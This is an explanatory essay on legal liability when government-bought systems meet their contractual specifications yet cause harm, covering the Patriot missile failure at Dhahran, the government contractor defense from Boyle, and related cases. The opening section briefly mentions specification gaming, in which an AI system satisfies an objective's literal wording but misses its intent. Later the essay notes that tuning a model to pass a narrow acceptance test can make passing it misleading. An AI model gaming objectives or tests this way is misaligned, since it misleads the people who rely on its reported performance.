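# Who answers for harm when an AI system meets its contractual specification

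## How can a system meet its specification and still cause harm?

When a government buys a weapon, a vehicle or a piece of software, the contract includes a specification, which states what the delivered system must be or do. A company that delivers exactly that has kept its promise. The system can still hurt someone, often because it is used in conditions the contract didn't cover. Who answers for the harm then depends on contract law, injury law and the rules that shield governments from lawsuits. American courts have dealt with this question for decades in cases about military hardware. It now also arises for artificial intelligence, which armed forces are buying and whose behavior is hard to describe in advance. A closely related problem in AI research is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its author intended.

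### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

One well-documented case involves no machine learning. On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defense battery guarding the area did not fire. The main official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by its audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO).

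Raytheon designed and built the Patriot, originally as a weapon against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe. The designers expected targets flying at up to about Mach 2 and crews that would move often, operating for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia, the Army generally kept its batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. Alpha Battery, the unit protecting Dhahran Air Base, had been running for over 100 hours without a break when the Scud arrived.

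Running time mattered because the computer lost a little time with each tick of its clock. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 1/10 never end (0.000110011001100...), and the computer's 24-bit registers, which held the numbers it calculated with, cut them off. *The Patriot Missile Failure* (Arnold, 2000) puts the loss at about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. A hundred hours contain 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, for a total loss of about 0.34 seconds.

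That is a long time for a Scud. Once the radar had detected something that looked like one, the software predicted where the object should appear next and then examined only a window around that point, the "range gate". An object that turned up inside the gate was a confirmed target. If nothing turned up there, the system did not engage. An error in time moved the gate by the target's speed multiplied by the error, and GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

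| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target now outside the gate) |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in the last column don't match the Scud speed GAO gives, which is 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 meters per second. At that speed, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 meters. The table seems to be based on a speed nearer 2,000 meters per second. The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome, because the shift grows in proportion to running time. At either speed, the gate was five times as far off after 100 hours as after 20 hours, the point at which tracking failed.

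The rounding error caused the miss only because an improvement to the software was incomplete. As Skeel (1992) pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses. If both times are short by the same one part in a million, so is the interval, and the error is trivial. While adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the interval was off by the full 0.34 seconds that had accumulated.

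Some doubt about the cause remains, because nobody recorded what Alpha Battery's computer did that night. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents, reported that investigators thought the software fault was the most likely cause but that the exact reason would never be known for sure. GAO examined the relevant code and names the software fault as the cause without that reservation.

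The Army knew about the drift two weeks before the attack. On February 11 its Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had moved by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, though they could have calculated the answer, 20 hours, by simple proportion. They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. In the meantime, restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

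Accounts differ on whether anyone told the crews. The Seattle Times reported that the technicians sent no alert because they considered the problem minor. According to GAO, whose account is later and more thorough, the project office did send a message on February 21, saying that "very long run times" could shift the gate. But the message did not specify how long was too long, so a crew could have read it and changed nothing.

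It is less clear what Raytheon knew. GAO attributes the wartime software changes to the Army's project office and does not discuss whether the company knew about the drift. *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student seminar paper by Saǧlam (2016), cites congressional hearings for the claim that the Army and Raytheon together assessed and incorporated one Scud-related change in less than a week in 1990. If so, the roles of customer and developer already overlapped.

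### Buyer, builder, operator and injured person

The case involves four roles. The buyer, the government body that acquires the system, was the Army. The builder, the company that designs or supplies it, was Raytheon. The operator was Alpha Battery. The injured people were soldiers in the barracks, who had no say in the contract and no control over the battery. At Dhahran, the Army and its personnel filled three of the four roles, which is common in military accidents but not universal. Israeli commanders ran some of the Patriots in that war, and a stray missile can also hit a civilian.

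The builder's obligations to the buyer depend heavily on how the specification is written. A design specification prescribes how to build the system. For the Patriot's clock, it might have read "store time as a count of tenths of a second in a 24-bit register". A performance specification sets a required result and leaves the method to the builder, as in "predict the position of a target flying at Mach 5 to within 50 meters". (Both examples are invented; the real specifications are confidential.) The buyer chose any prescribed method that turns out to be dangerous, but if the builder was free to choose the method, the choice of a 24-bit clock looks much more like the builder's own.

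Real contracts mix the two and add rules about process. *United States Ex Rel. LeBlanc v. Raytheon Co* (Lindsay, 1995), a federal court decision, describes Patriot contracts with extensive requirements for design, manufacture, recordkeeping, inspection and testing. One requirement was a general military quality standard that had no provisions specific to the Patriot and required checks that the product met its other specifications. Raytheon's lawyer called the standard "an empty vessel", and the judge thought the phrase apt.

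A performance specification can also allow some failure. In 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, and his widow sued Raytheon. According to *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008), the company answered that the Army had long known the limits of the system's ability to identify targets and had set acceptable ones. No court tested that claim. If it is true, a Patriot could occasionally mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and still meet the Army's specification.

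### What acceptance proves

Acceptance is the buyer's formal act of taking delivery of goods as meeting the contract. It normally follows inspection and testing. Afterwards, the buyer can reject the goods only on narrow grounds, such as a defect that reasonable inspection would not have found (a latent defect).

Passing a test is evidence of how a system performs under the conditions tested. Suppose the Army had tested the modified Patriot software for eight hours, longer than the few hours that the designers expected a battery to spend in one place. The gate would have been off by 55 meters, but the target would still have been inside it, and the system would probably have passed. Nobody could have predicted a failure at 20 hours from that result without measuring the drift and extrapolating it. The Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot after the war.

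Acceptance tests are also limited by timing, because a buyer may go on changing a system for years after accepting it. The Patriot's software was modified six times during the Gulf conflict alone. By Skeel's account, such a modification introduced the fatal inconsistency, so an acceptance test from the 1980s, however long, could not have caught it.

### Departure, error and silence

A delivered system and its specification can fail to match what people needed in three ways. The system may not meet the specification, as when the contract calls for 100 hours of continuous running and the system manages 20. The specification may be wrong, as when it sets a running time limit of a few hours for a system that the Army will leave on for days. Or the specification may leave something out, as when it doesn't mention running time at all. A circumstance that the specification doesn't mention and that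 later contributes to harm is an omitted condition.

It is unclear which of these happened at Dhahran. Ladkin (2015) notes in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* that GAO never says whether the system requirements contained a time limit. GAO writes only that nobody expected the Patriot to operate continuously for long periods, which is weaker than a written term. The requirements therefore seem most likely to have set no time limit, but this is a guess because the public has not seen them. The software change was also only half finished. Whoever added the accurate routine presumably meant it to apply wherever the program needed it, so the code may have departed from its programmers' plan even if the contract said nothing relevant.

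Responsibility depends largely on how the failure is classified. If the product departs from the specification, the builder has broken its promise. If the specification is wrong, the buyer asked for the wrong thing, though the builder may have known better and said nothing. Responsibility is harder to assign when the specification doesn't address the issue, because perhaps nobody made a decision. Ladkin would apply a professional norm in that case: a competent software engineer represents a quantity in a form that allows correct arithmetic, whether or not a customer asks for it. An injured person would argue much the same. The builder would reply that the customer ordered a mobile system for short engagements, that protection against every other use costs money, and that the customer was responsible for deciding how much of it to buy. Both arguments have force, and a legal rule has to favor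 one or avoid the choice.

### Contract, tort, immunity and preemption

A contract claim rests on a promise, and as a rule only the parties to the contract can bring the claim. The Army could have complained to Raytheon about a Patriot that did not meet its specification, but the soldiers in the barracks were not parties to the contract.

An injured person therefore usually sues in tort, the law of civil suits for injury that do not depend on a contract between the parties. The widow's suit over the 2003 accident was largely a tort suit. Among other things, it accused Raytheon of negligence in designing and making the system.

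Under sovereign immunity, the government itself can be sued only where it has consented. The United States has consented to many injury suits, but the courts make an exception for members of the armed forces whose injuries are "incident to service". They read the phrase broadly. A month before Dhahran, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Court Again Rejects Suits Over Servicemen's Deaths* that the families of three servicemen had lost because even a trip to Disneyland counted as incident to service if the armed forces sponsored it. The exception applies far more clearly to soldiers in a wartime barracks.

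That leaves the builder, but suits against it face preemption, the displacement of state law by conflicting federal law. US tort law is mostly state law, while the design of weapons is a federal matter. In *Boyle* (1988), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts some suits over the design of military equipment if, among other conditions, the government approved "reasonably precise specifications" and the equipment conformed to them.

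There seems to be no published decision in an injury suit by the families of the Dhahran dead, although a claim could have been filed or settled without producing one. Roland LeBlanc, a former Raytheon employee, later brought a different kind of case under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue in the government's name over fraudulent demands for payment. He alleged that Raytheon had delivered Patriots that did not meet their specifications and had covered up their failures. Judge Lindsay dismissed the suit because the allegations were already public when LeBlanc filed, and the law then barred private suits based on public disclosures. The appeals court agreed a few months later in a short opinion by Selya, *LeBlanc v. Raytheon Company* (1995). Neither court decided whether the missiles had met their specifications, and LeBlanc did not claim to have seen the specifications.

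The suit over the Navy pilot also ended without an answer. Judge Stearns accepted that the widow could make an initial case from public information. But the Secretary of the Army had invoked the state secrets privilege over the Patriot's technical details, and without them Raytheon could not show what the Army had specified and approved. Stearns dismissed the case because the company could not fairly defend itself.

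### Why learned models make silence more common

Incomplete specifications are an old complaint about software. In a review of mission-critical military systems, GAO listed ill-defined and changing requirements as a recurring problem, along with flawed testing. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) says that requirements written in ordinary language often lack precision, so software can meet them and still not perform as people anticipated. More formal specifications would help, but many practitioners find them difficult to write.

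Machine learning adds a different difficulty because nobody writes a learned model's rules line by line. Training on examples sets the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. There may be billions of them, and a reviewer cannot read them the way a programmer reads code. The Patriot's fault was intelligible once someone looked, because the error grew linearly with running time and anyone with the Israeli measurement could have calculated how large it would become. In a neural network, by contrast, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and the National Academies warn that the network may behave incorrectly when given an input unlike any it has processed before. Good results in two tested conditions are therefore weak evidence of how the network will perform in a third.

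*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI weapons could fail outside the conditions they were trained or tested in. In one scenario, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, a model trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe performs worse in the tropics. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the weakness behind them is well documented. The paper adds that repeatedly tuning a model against one narrow test setting can fit it to that setting. So the more a builder works to pass a buyer's acceptance test, the less a pass may indicate about how the model will perform elsewhere.

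The people who write a specification can list only the conditions they think of, such as temperature, target speed or hours of running. A learned model may also be sensitive to variations that a human would expect to be irrelevant, so even a careful drafter would have no reason to list them. A sweeping requirement, such as correctly identifying vehicles in all terrain, would make every mistake a violation of the specification, but no builder could test for it and few would agree to it at an acceptable price. A more realistic contract would require a certain accuracy on an agreed set of test images, but it would set no requirement for places the images do not show.

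## When does a government specification protect the builder?

If an injured person sues the builder of a government system, the builder has two main defenses under American federal law, both created by the Supreme Court rather than by statute. The Yearsley defense covers a contractor that did what the government told it to do. The government contractor defense covers a product whose design the government approved, and it matters more for weapons and other equipment.

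### Work the government ordered

The Yearsley family owned farmland along the Missouri River. The W. A. Ross Construction Company, working under a federal contract to improve navigation, built two dikes upstream of the farm and one opposite it. The dikes pushed the current from the Iowa shore to the Nebraska shore, where it washed away about 95 acres. The company also churned the water with its steamboats' paddle wheels, though an appeals court found that this did no more than "hasten the inevitable".

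The family lost in the Supreme Court in *Yearsley v. Ross Const Co* (1940). The contractor was not liable for carrying out the work because Congress had the power to order it and federal officials had directed it. A contractor is still liable for harm if it goes beyond the authority the government gave it, or if the government had no power to give that authority. If the erosion amounted to a taking of the family's property, the government had implicitly promised to pay for it, and the family could sue for the money in the Court of Claims.

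A Navy recruiting campaign led to a dispute over the first limit. The Navy hired a marketing company, Campbell-Ewald, to text people who had agreed to receive messages, but Jose Gomez received them without having agreed, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2016). The company invoked Yearsley and won in the trial court. The appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court sided with Gomez because the Navy had authorized messages only to people who consented.

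### Why a builder may have to go through a trial first

Lower courts often called the Yearsley rule an immunity, and the label affected how they handled cases. Venable's *Fourth Circuit Decision Clarifies Scope of Yearsley Sovereign Immunity to Government Contractors* (2018) describes a suit against General Dynamics Information Technology over automated calls that advertised health insurance. The trial court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, meaning it had no power to hear the case, and the appeals court agreed.

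The Supreme Court rejected the label in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on February 25, 2026. GEO runs a private detention center in Aurora, Colorado, for the federal immigration agency. Alejandro Menocal, a detainee there in 2014, sued over two of its work policies. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. GEO said its government contract required both policies. The trial judge found no such requirement in the contract and concluded that GEO had developed the rules independently and "far exceeded its contractual obligations".

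GEO tried to appeal before trial, which federal courts seldom allow. They make an exception for a true immunity because it is a right not to stand trial, and that right would be lost if the trial went ahead. The Supreme Court held that Yearsley gives a contractor only a defense to liability, because it protects only contractors that stay within a valid authorization and so have done nothing unlawful. An immunity can protect even unlawful conduct. Justice Kagan added in her opinion that the government's own immunity does not pass to those who work for it.

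No justice dissented, but Justice Alito thought the reasoning too simple. Courts treat qualified immunity, which protects officials from some damages suits, as an immunity even though it also often depends on whether the official broke the law. He would have asked whether waiting for an appeal would damage an important public interest, and he concluded that it would not.

Since the Supreme Court's ruling in Menocal's suit, a builder whose Yearsley defense is rejected before trial must usually go through and pay for the trial, and perhaps lose, before an appeals court will review the defense. Menocal's suit began in 2014 and still had not reached trial when the Court ruled. A judge can still end a suit early by accepting the defense, and a separate statute lets a judge send an unsettled legal question up for early appeal if the appeals court agrees to take it. The ruling therefore hurts builders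 most when the parties disagree about what the government authorized, because it gives a builder more reason to settle even if it would probably have won on appeal.

### The helicopter hatch

Yearsley fits a contractor that carries out the government's plan, but less well when the builder draws up much of the design itself, as weapons makers usually do. The Supreme Court dealt with that situation in a case about a helicopter.

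In April 1983 a Marine Corps CH-53D helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. He alleged that Sikorsky had caused the crash by badly repairing part of the automatic flight controls. He also alleged that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, so water pressure held it shut when the craft was submerged, and because other equipment blocked access to the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000 without stating which claim it accepted.

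The appeals court rejected both claims. It found too little evidence that Sikorsky, and not the Navy, had done the faulty repair work. It rejected the claim about the hatch under a "military contractor defense" that it had recognized in another case the same day. The Supreme Court approved that defense by five votes to four in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988).

Congress had passed no statute on the subject, so Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, had to explain why federal law should displace Virginia's injury law. He argued that a suit against a military supplier involved a federal interest because federal law already governed both the government's rights and duties under its own contracts and the liability of federal officials for their work, and the suit touched on both. It would also affect what the government could buy, since a supplier facing liability would either refuse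 to make the design or charge more for it. Yearsley had involved a contract for work, and Scalia saw no reason to treat a contract for equipment differently.

Even where there is a federal interest, state law gives way only if it significantly conflicts with federal policy. Scalia found that the hatch Virginia law allegedly required conflicted directly with the one in the government's specifications, because Sikorsky could not supply both. He accepted that many purchases create no such conflict, such as when the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity or orders a stock helicopter by model number.

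Scalia then needed a principle to separate the conflicts that matter from those that don't. Several lower courts had borrowed the rule that stops service members from suing the government over injuries incident to service. Scalia thought this rule was too broad because it would protect the maker of any ordinary product that hurt a soldier. He also thought it was too narrow because it would not protect the maker of a fighter jet if a civilian sued over engine noise, even though the choice of engine was just as much a military decision.

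Scalia found a better fit in the Federal Tort Claims Act, in which the United States consents to many injury suits. The act withholds that consent for "discretionary" functions, even if an official abuses the discretion. Scalia reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment is such a function because officials must balance technical, military and social considerations, including the trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness. If juries could second-guess those choices by making builders pay, the builders would raise their prices, and the government would bear the cost of decisions that Congress had shielded. He thought it would be odd to protect the government when it makes a weapon itself but not when it hires someone else to make it.

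From this the majority derived three conditions. A builder escapes state-law liability for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the builder told the government about any dangers that the builder knew of and the government did not.

Approval and conformity together ensure that a government officer, and not just the builder, considered the feature at issue. Without the warning condition, a builder that discovered a danger would have a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure might lose it the contract and it would face no penalty for silence. Officials would then decide without the information they most needed.

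Boyle's father had proposed a stricter test, which one appeals court already used. It protected a builder only if the builder had played at most a minimal part in the design, or had warned the government of the risks and of known alternatives and the government had clearly told it to go ahead. Scalia conceded that this might be a perfectly reasonable rule of injury law. But he reasoned that a design can embody a government policy choice even if the builder drew it, and he did not want to discourage builders from contributing to designs.

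The Supreme Court left open whether Sikorsky met the conditions. A jury decides whether the facts establish the defense, and the appeals court's opinion was unclear about whether the judges had weighed the evidence themselves or had concluded that no reasonable jury could find for the father. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify which it had done.

### The dissents

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, thought that creating the defense was not the Court's job. Contractors had been asking Congress for protection for years, and he listed six bills introduced since 1979, none of which had given them the defense. Justice Stevens similarly argued in a short separate dissent that legislators should weigh the efficiency of a huge government program against the rights of individuals.

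Brennan also thought Yearsley gave the majority little support. The dike builder had followed lines that government engineers set, while Sikorsky had helped to design the helicopter. The landowners in Yearsley could also seek compensation from the government. Brennan noted that a federal statute, the Death on the High Seas Act, would have let Boyle's family sue if the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out. He could not see how a suit under state law would conflict with federal policy if federal law allowed such a suit. Scalia replied in a footnote that the defense might apply to that statute too.

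The majority and Brennan disagreed most deeply about money. The majority assumed that liability would raise prices and leave the government worse off. Brennan answered that liability also gives builders a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the expected harm. The government pays when its soldiers die and its helicopters sink, so safer designs might save it more than it loses to higher prices. He called the majority's fear of a burden on the Treasury "unsupported speculation". His argument was equally theoretical, and neither side measured how much contractors raise prices or how much liability improves designs.

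Brennan worried most about the rule's reach. He read it as covering anything the government ordered to its own plans, including mail trucks and office elevators, and as applying to injured civilians as well as soldiers. It would protect a builder that missed a flaw any competent engineer would have caught, as long as a procurement officer had approved sufficiently precise plans, even if the officer lacked the expertise to notice the flaw or did not care. How serious this problem became would depend on what later courts accepted as approval.

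### Rubber stamps and real review

The USS *Grayback* was a Navy submarine that could send out divers from a flooded chamber on its deck. On the night of January 16, 1982, five divers died while draining the chamber after a dive, because the valve that let in air was not fully open and a vacuum formed as the water left. Their families sued General Dynamics, which had designed the chamber.

The Navy had set out the basic concept in a 339-page document, but only two pages and a one-page diagram dealt with the diving system. General Dynamics sent 37 employees to a Navy shipyard, where they produced 71 pages of working drawings. A government employee signed every drawing in a box marked "approved". The design gave the diver at the controls no way to see whether the air valve was fully open, and it had no backup to prevent a vacuum or warn of one. It also departed from the Navy's concept, in which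 the diver would operate everything from inside an air-filled plexiglass bubble. The wheel for the air valve was outside the bubble, out of the diver's reach.

The trial judge assigned 80 percent of the fault to General Dynamics and 20 percent to the Navy. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states, upheld the judgment for the families. The company was liable despite the signatures because government approval has to involve some judgment or policy choice, and merely accepting the builder's work does not count. A builder that makes the real decision about the defective feature stays liable even if an official has stamped the drawings. The families had sued under federal maritime law, including the Death on the High Seas Act, but the court still examined the Boyle defense, much as Scalia's footnote had suggested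 a court might.

General Dynamics did better in a case about its F-16 fighter. Air Force Captain Theodore Harduvel died in November 1982 when his plane flew into clouds and hit a mountain ridge in South Korea. His widow's experts blamed "wire chafing", in which vibration rubs electrical wires against each other or against the plane's structure. They believed this had caused short circuits and cut power to his flight instruments. The company's experts blamed a reaction to medication. A jury sided with the widow and awarded $3.1 million.

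The Eleventh Circuit's *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989) reversed the award. The trial had used a stricter test, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Boyle* while the case was on appeal. Applying the conditions from *Boyle*, the court found that the Air Force had reviewed the design closely rather than just signing drawings. It had examined the company's specifications, drawings and blueprints, and had assigned one group of engineers to the electrical system. Between 1973 and 1975, before production began, it held a preliminary design review, a critical design review and an audit of the physical configuration. It kept reviewing the design afterward and asked for more wiring capacity in the group of planes that included Harduvel's. The court described the process as a "continuous back and forth".

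Courts therefore look at what officials did with the plans, whoever drew them. The Fifth Circuit's *Kerstetter v. Pacific Scientific Company* (2000) lists the usual signs of substantive review: the government examines drawings, evaluates the work from time to time, criticizes it and tests it extensively. In that case, a seat harness in a Navy training aircraft came open during a maneuver, throwing the instructor out through the canopy. Before ordering 120 aircraft, the Navy had tested an earlier version of the harness, found faults, recommended changes, and then tested and praised the revised version. That was ample approval, even though nobody had yet discovered that the control stick could hit the buckle and release it.

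As the harness case suggests, officials need only evaluate the feature that contains the defect, even if they do not notice the defect itself. This greatly favors builders, since a government that had understood the danger would often have asked for a different design. The rule follows from the majority's reasoning in Boyle, which protects the government's choice of design whether or not the choice was a good one. It also means that a serious, well-staffed review can miss a fatal flaw and still protect the builder from liability for it.

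Discussing the work with the government does not protect a builder if the discussion leaves the important choice open. Before Hurricane Katrina, the Army Corps of Engineers hired Washington Group International to clear an industrial site beside a canal in New Orleans. The company dug out buried structures and refilled the holes. When nearby levees failed in 2005, flood victims claimed that the fill was poorly chosen and badly compacted and had let water seep under them. The Corps had commented on several rounds of the company's plans, rejected one proposal as too expensive and suggested using soil from the site. But it required only that the fill be clean, uncontaminated and not full of debris, and its representative testified that he could not say for certain what was in the hole.

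The defense failed in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010), and the suit could proceed, because the specifications lacked reasonable detail about what the fill should consist of and how the contractor should compact it. They did not have to mention seepage. The court found that the Army Corps of Engineers had considered only cost when choosing the fill. It also held that precise terms for one part of a project do not protect the builder on the rest. A builder must show that the government approved the specific feature that the injured person complains about.

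That showing depends on technical records, which is why the state secrets privilege was decisive in the suit over the Navy pilot.

According to *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, a 2026 newsletter from the law firm Wiley, all these defenses protect a contractor when it does what the government directed and leave it exposed when it uses independent discretion. That rule describes Yearsley well but needs a qualification for product design. The F-16's builder used a great deal of discretion in proposing the wiring, but it was protected because the Air Force studied the proposal and then adopted it. A separate defense for contractors in war zones has become narrower since the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor* in April 2026.

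### What the builder knew

The warning condition covers only dangers the builder actually knew about. A builder does not lose the defense because it should have known about a danger or because reasonable testing would have revealed it. If neither side thought about a flaw, the builder had nothing to disclose. In the harness case, the Fifth Circuit based this rule on the Boyle majority's remark that builders should not be at risk for failing to identify every design defect.

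A builder also does not have to tell the government about dangers the government already knows about. The Air Force had known about chafing in the F-16 since 1979 or 1980, and much of the company's information came from the Air Force's own field reports. Harduvel's widow argued that the company had concealed how serious the problem was. She relied on a maintenance film, made by the company and released after the crash, which warned that chafing could have "disastrous" consequences. The Eleventh Circuit rejected her argument. Two months before the crash, the Air Force had ordered inspections every 100 flying hours and had warned that skipping them could cause the loss of aircraft systems. No one had reported a crash caused by chafing, and nothing in the record suggested that the company thought the danger was more serious than the Air Force did.

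The same defense later protected seven makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that contained toxic dioxin and was used by the US military in Vietnam. The Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for the companies that rested entirely on the contractor defense, so they must have met all three conditions, including the one about warnings.

Raytheon could probably have met this condition at Dhahran too, since the Army already had the Israeli data on clock drift. A plaintiff would have needed evidence that Raytheon knew of some further danger and withheld it, such as the running time at which tracking would fail. Such evidence is normally in a company's internal files. The builder has to prove the defense, but the Eleventh Circuit counted it against Harduvel's widow that she could not produce a single example of information kept from the Air Force.

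### Manufacturing defects and missing warnings

The government contractor defense, in its original form, applies only to design defects. A builder that makes a bad copy of a good design has departed from what the government approved, so there is no federal decision to protect. A single accident can lead to both kinds of claim. In a suit against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a design claim but sent a claim about defective metal back to the trial court for separate consideration.

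Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to describe a defect as one of manufacture. Harduvel's widow did so, and the jury agreed with her. The Eleventh Circuit held that federal law determines which kind of defect it is, regardless of how it is classified under state law or by the witnesses. Florida law would have let the jury infer a manufacturing defect from the destruction of the plane, once she had ruled out other causes. The court refused to apply that inference because military accidents so often destroy the equipment that the inference would have effectively eliminated the defense. Her remaining evidence included a report of protruding screws that might damage wires in seven F-16s still at the factory. The court thought protruding screws in seven planes out of a production block of 300 proved nothing about Harduvel's.

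She also argued that the plane did not conform if its wires chafed, because a military specification prohibited chafing. The court answered that this was a general warning for all military aircraft, not one specific to the F-16, and that otherwise any problem the government had declared undesirable would count as a manufacturing defect. The Fifth Circuit likewise holds that only detailed, quantitative specifications matter for the defense, not calls for a "failsafe" or "simple" product. A vague requirement is therefore not enough for a builder to prove approval or for an injured person to prove that the product fell short.

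Claims about missing warnings need another test. The warning condition in Boyle concerns what a builder tells the government, but injured people often complain that the builder failed to warn the pilot or operator. If a contract prescribes a part in detail but lets the builder write its own warnings, state law can require a warning without contradicting any federal decision.

For such claims, Kerstetter adapts the three conditions. The government must have exercised its own judgment about the warnings and approved them, and the builder must have supplied the approved warnings and told the government about dangers that only the builder knew. The trainer's makers met these conditions because the Navy had edited the warnings in the flight manual and had added one about harness release three years before the accident. Since the Navy knew of the danger, the companies did not have to warn the pilot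 directly.

The line between design and manufacture is easier to draw for wiring than for software. The Eleventh Circuit described it in two ways. Under the first, a manufacturing defect is an aberration in one item, while a design defect runs through the whole product line. Under the second, a manufacturing defect is a configuration nobody intended, while a design defect is an intended configuration with unwanted results. A chafed wire usually falls into the same category under both descriptions, but the Patriot's half-finished clock update does not. Every copy of that software had the same inconsistency, which suggests a design defect, but presumably nobody intended it, which suggests a manufacturing defect. Whether the builder of such a system could use the defense might depend on which description a court chose.

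## What happens when the specification is silent about the cause of the harm?

The government contractor defense protects a builder when officials considered the feature that hurt someone. Often they never considered it, because the specification sets a result and leaves the feature to the builder. Justice Scalia addressed this situation in *Boyle* with two hypothetical purchases.

Suppose the government orders an air conditioner, specifying the cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. State law requires makers of such units to include a switch that cuts the power when the motor overheats. The contract neither requires nor forbids the switch, so the maker can install one and comply with both the contract and state law. If it leaves the switch out and a unit catches fire, a jury can make it pay without contradicting any federal decision.

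In the second example, a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and the model happens to have escape hatches that open outward. Strictly, the maker can't change the hatch and still fill the order, because a helicopter with a different hatch would not be the one the officer ordered. Scalia still allowed the suit, because the officer gave no thought to the hatch and so the government has no significant interest in it. A private customer who orders an aircraft by model number and gets exactly that can also sue the maker for negligence. The example matters for anything the government buys off the shelf, including commercial AI models.

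Liability would presumably raise the price of air conditioners and stock helicopters too, so Scalia's concern about cost can't explain the defense by itself. In both examples, the government made no decision about the feature that a jury could second-guess.

### The bombing at Bagram

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the air conditioner example in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case that involved no product. Fluor worked for the Army at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. A policy called "Afghan First" required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the local economy and stabilize the Afghan government. Ahmad Nayeb got a job with a Fluor subcontractor in a vehicle yard. The military had screened him, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway.

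On Veterans Day in 2016, Nayeb walked toward a race on the base wearing a suicide vest. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Base rules required the company to escort Nayeb and keep him in constant view everywhere except at his work site, but its supervisors poorly understood who was supposed to watch him. He slept on the job and left his work area without an excuse, and Fluor did not discipline him adequately. It let him check out tools he didn't need for his work, which he used to make the bomb. At the end of his shift, nobody escorted him to the exit, because Fluor relied on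 a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee. On the day of the attack, he moved around the base undetected for nearly an hour.

Hencely sued under South Carolina law, claiming negligence in supervising Nayeb, letting him have the tools, and keeping him employed. He lost in the lower courts under a doctrine called "battlefield preemption". The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't allow suits against the government arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for South Carolina and nearby states, inferred that Congress wanted to keep state injury law off the battlefield altogether. The court's rule would block such a suit against any contractor integrated into combat activities under military command, even one that had disobeyed the military.

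The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that no statute or constitutional provision displaced Hencely's claims, since the exception for combatant activities protects only the government. *Boyle* did not help Fluor either. Even if the government had a special interest in regulating its overseas bases, South Carolina's duty to supervise an employee carefully did not conflict with the Army's instruction to do the same. The military had required Fluor to hire Afghans but, by Hencely's account, had not required it to leave Nayeb unsupervised or give him tools he did not need.

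Fluor and the federal government, which supported it, also argued that the Constitution's grant of war powers rules out such suits. Thomas responded by citing older cases, including one from 1804 in which the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship under orders that went beyond what Congress had authorized. He added that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 that *Boyle* did not cover service contracts and that they should not expect to use the government's sovereignty to escape responsibility for their own actions.

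Summarizing *Boyle*, Thomas wrote in the opinion that state law would generally survive when the government's specifications were "silent as to the complained-of defect in the product". This is the Supreme Court's clearest statement of the point since 1988, but the case did not involve a silent specification. Fluor had a contract for services rather than equipment, and the Army had found that it breached express duties. A lower court in a product case still has to work out what counts as silence.

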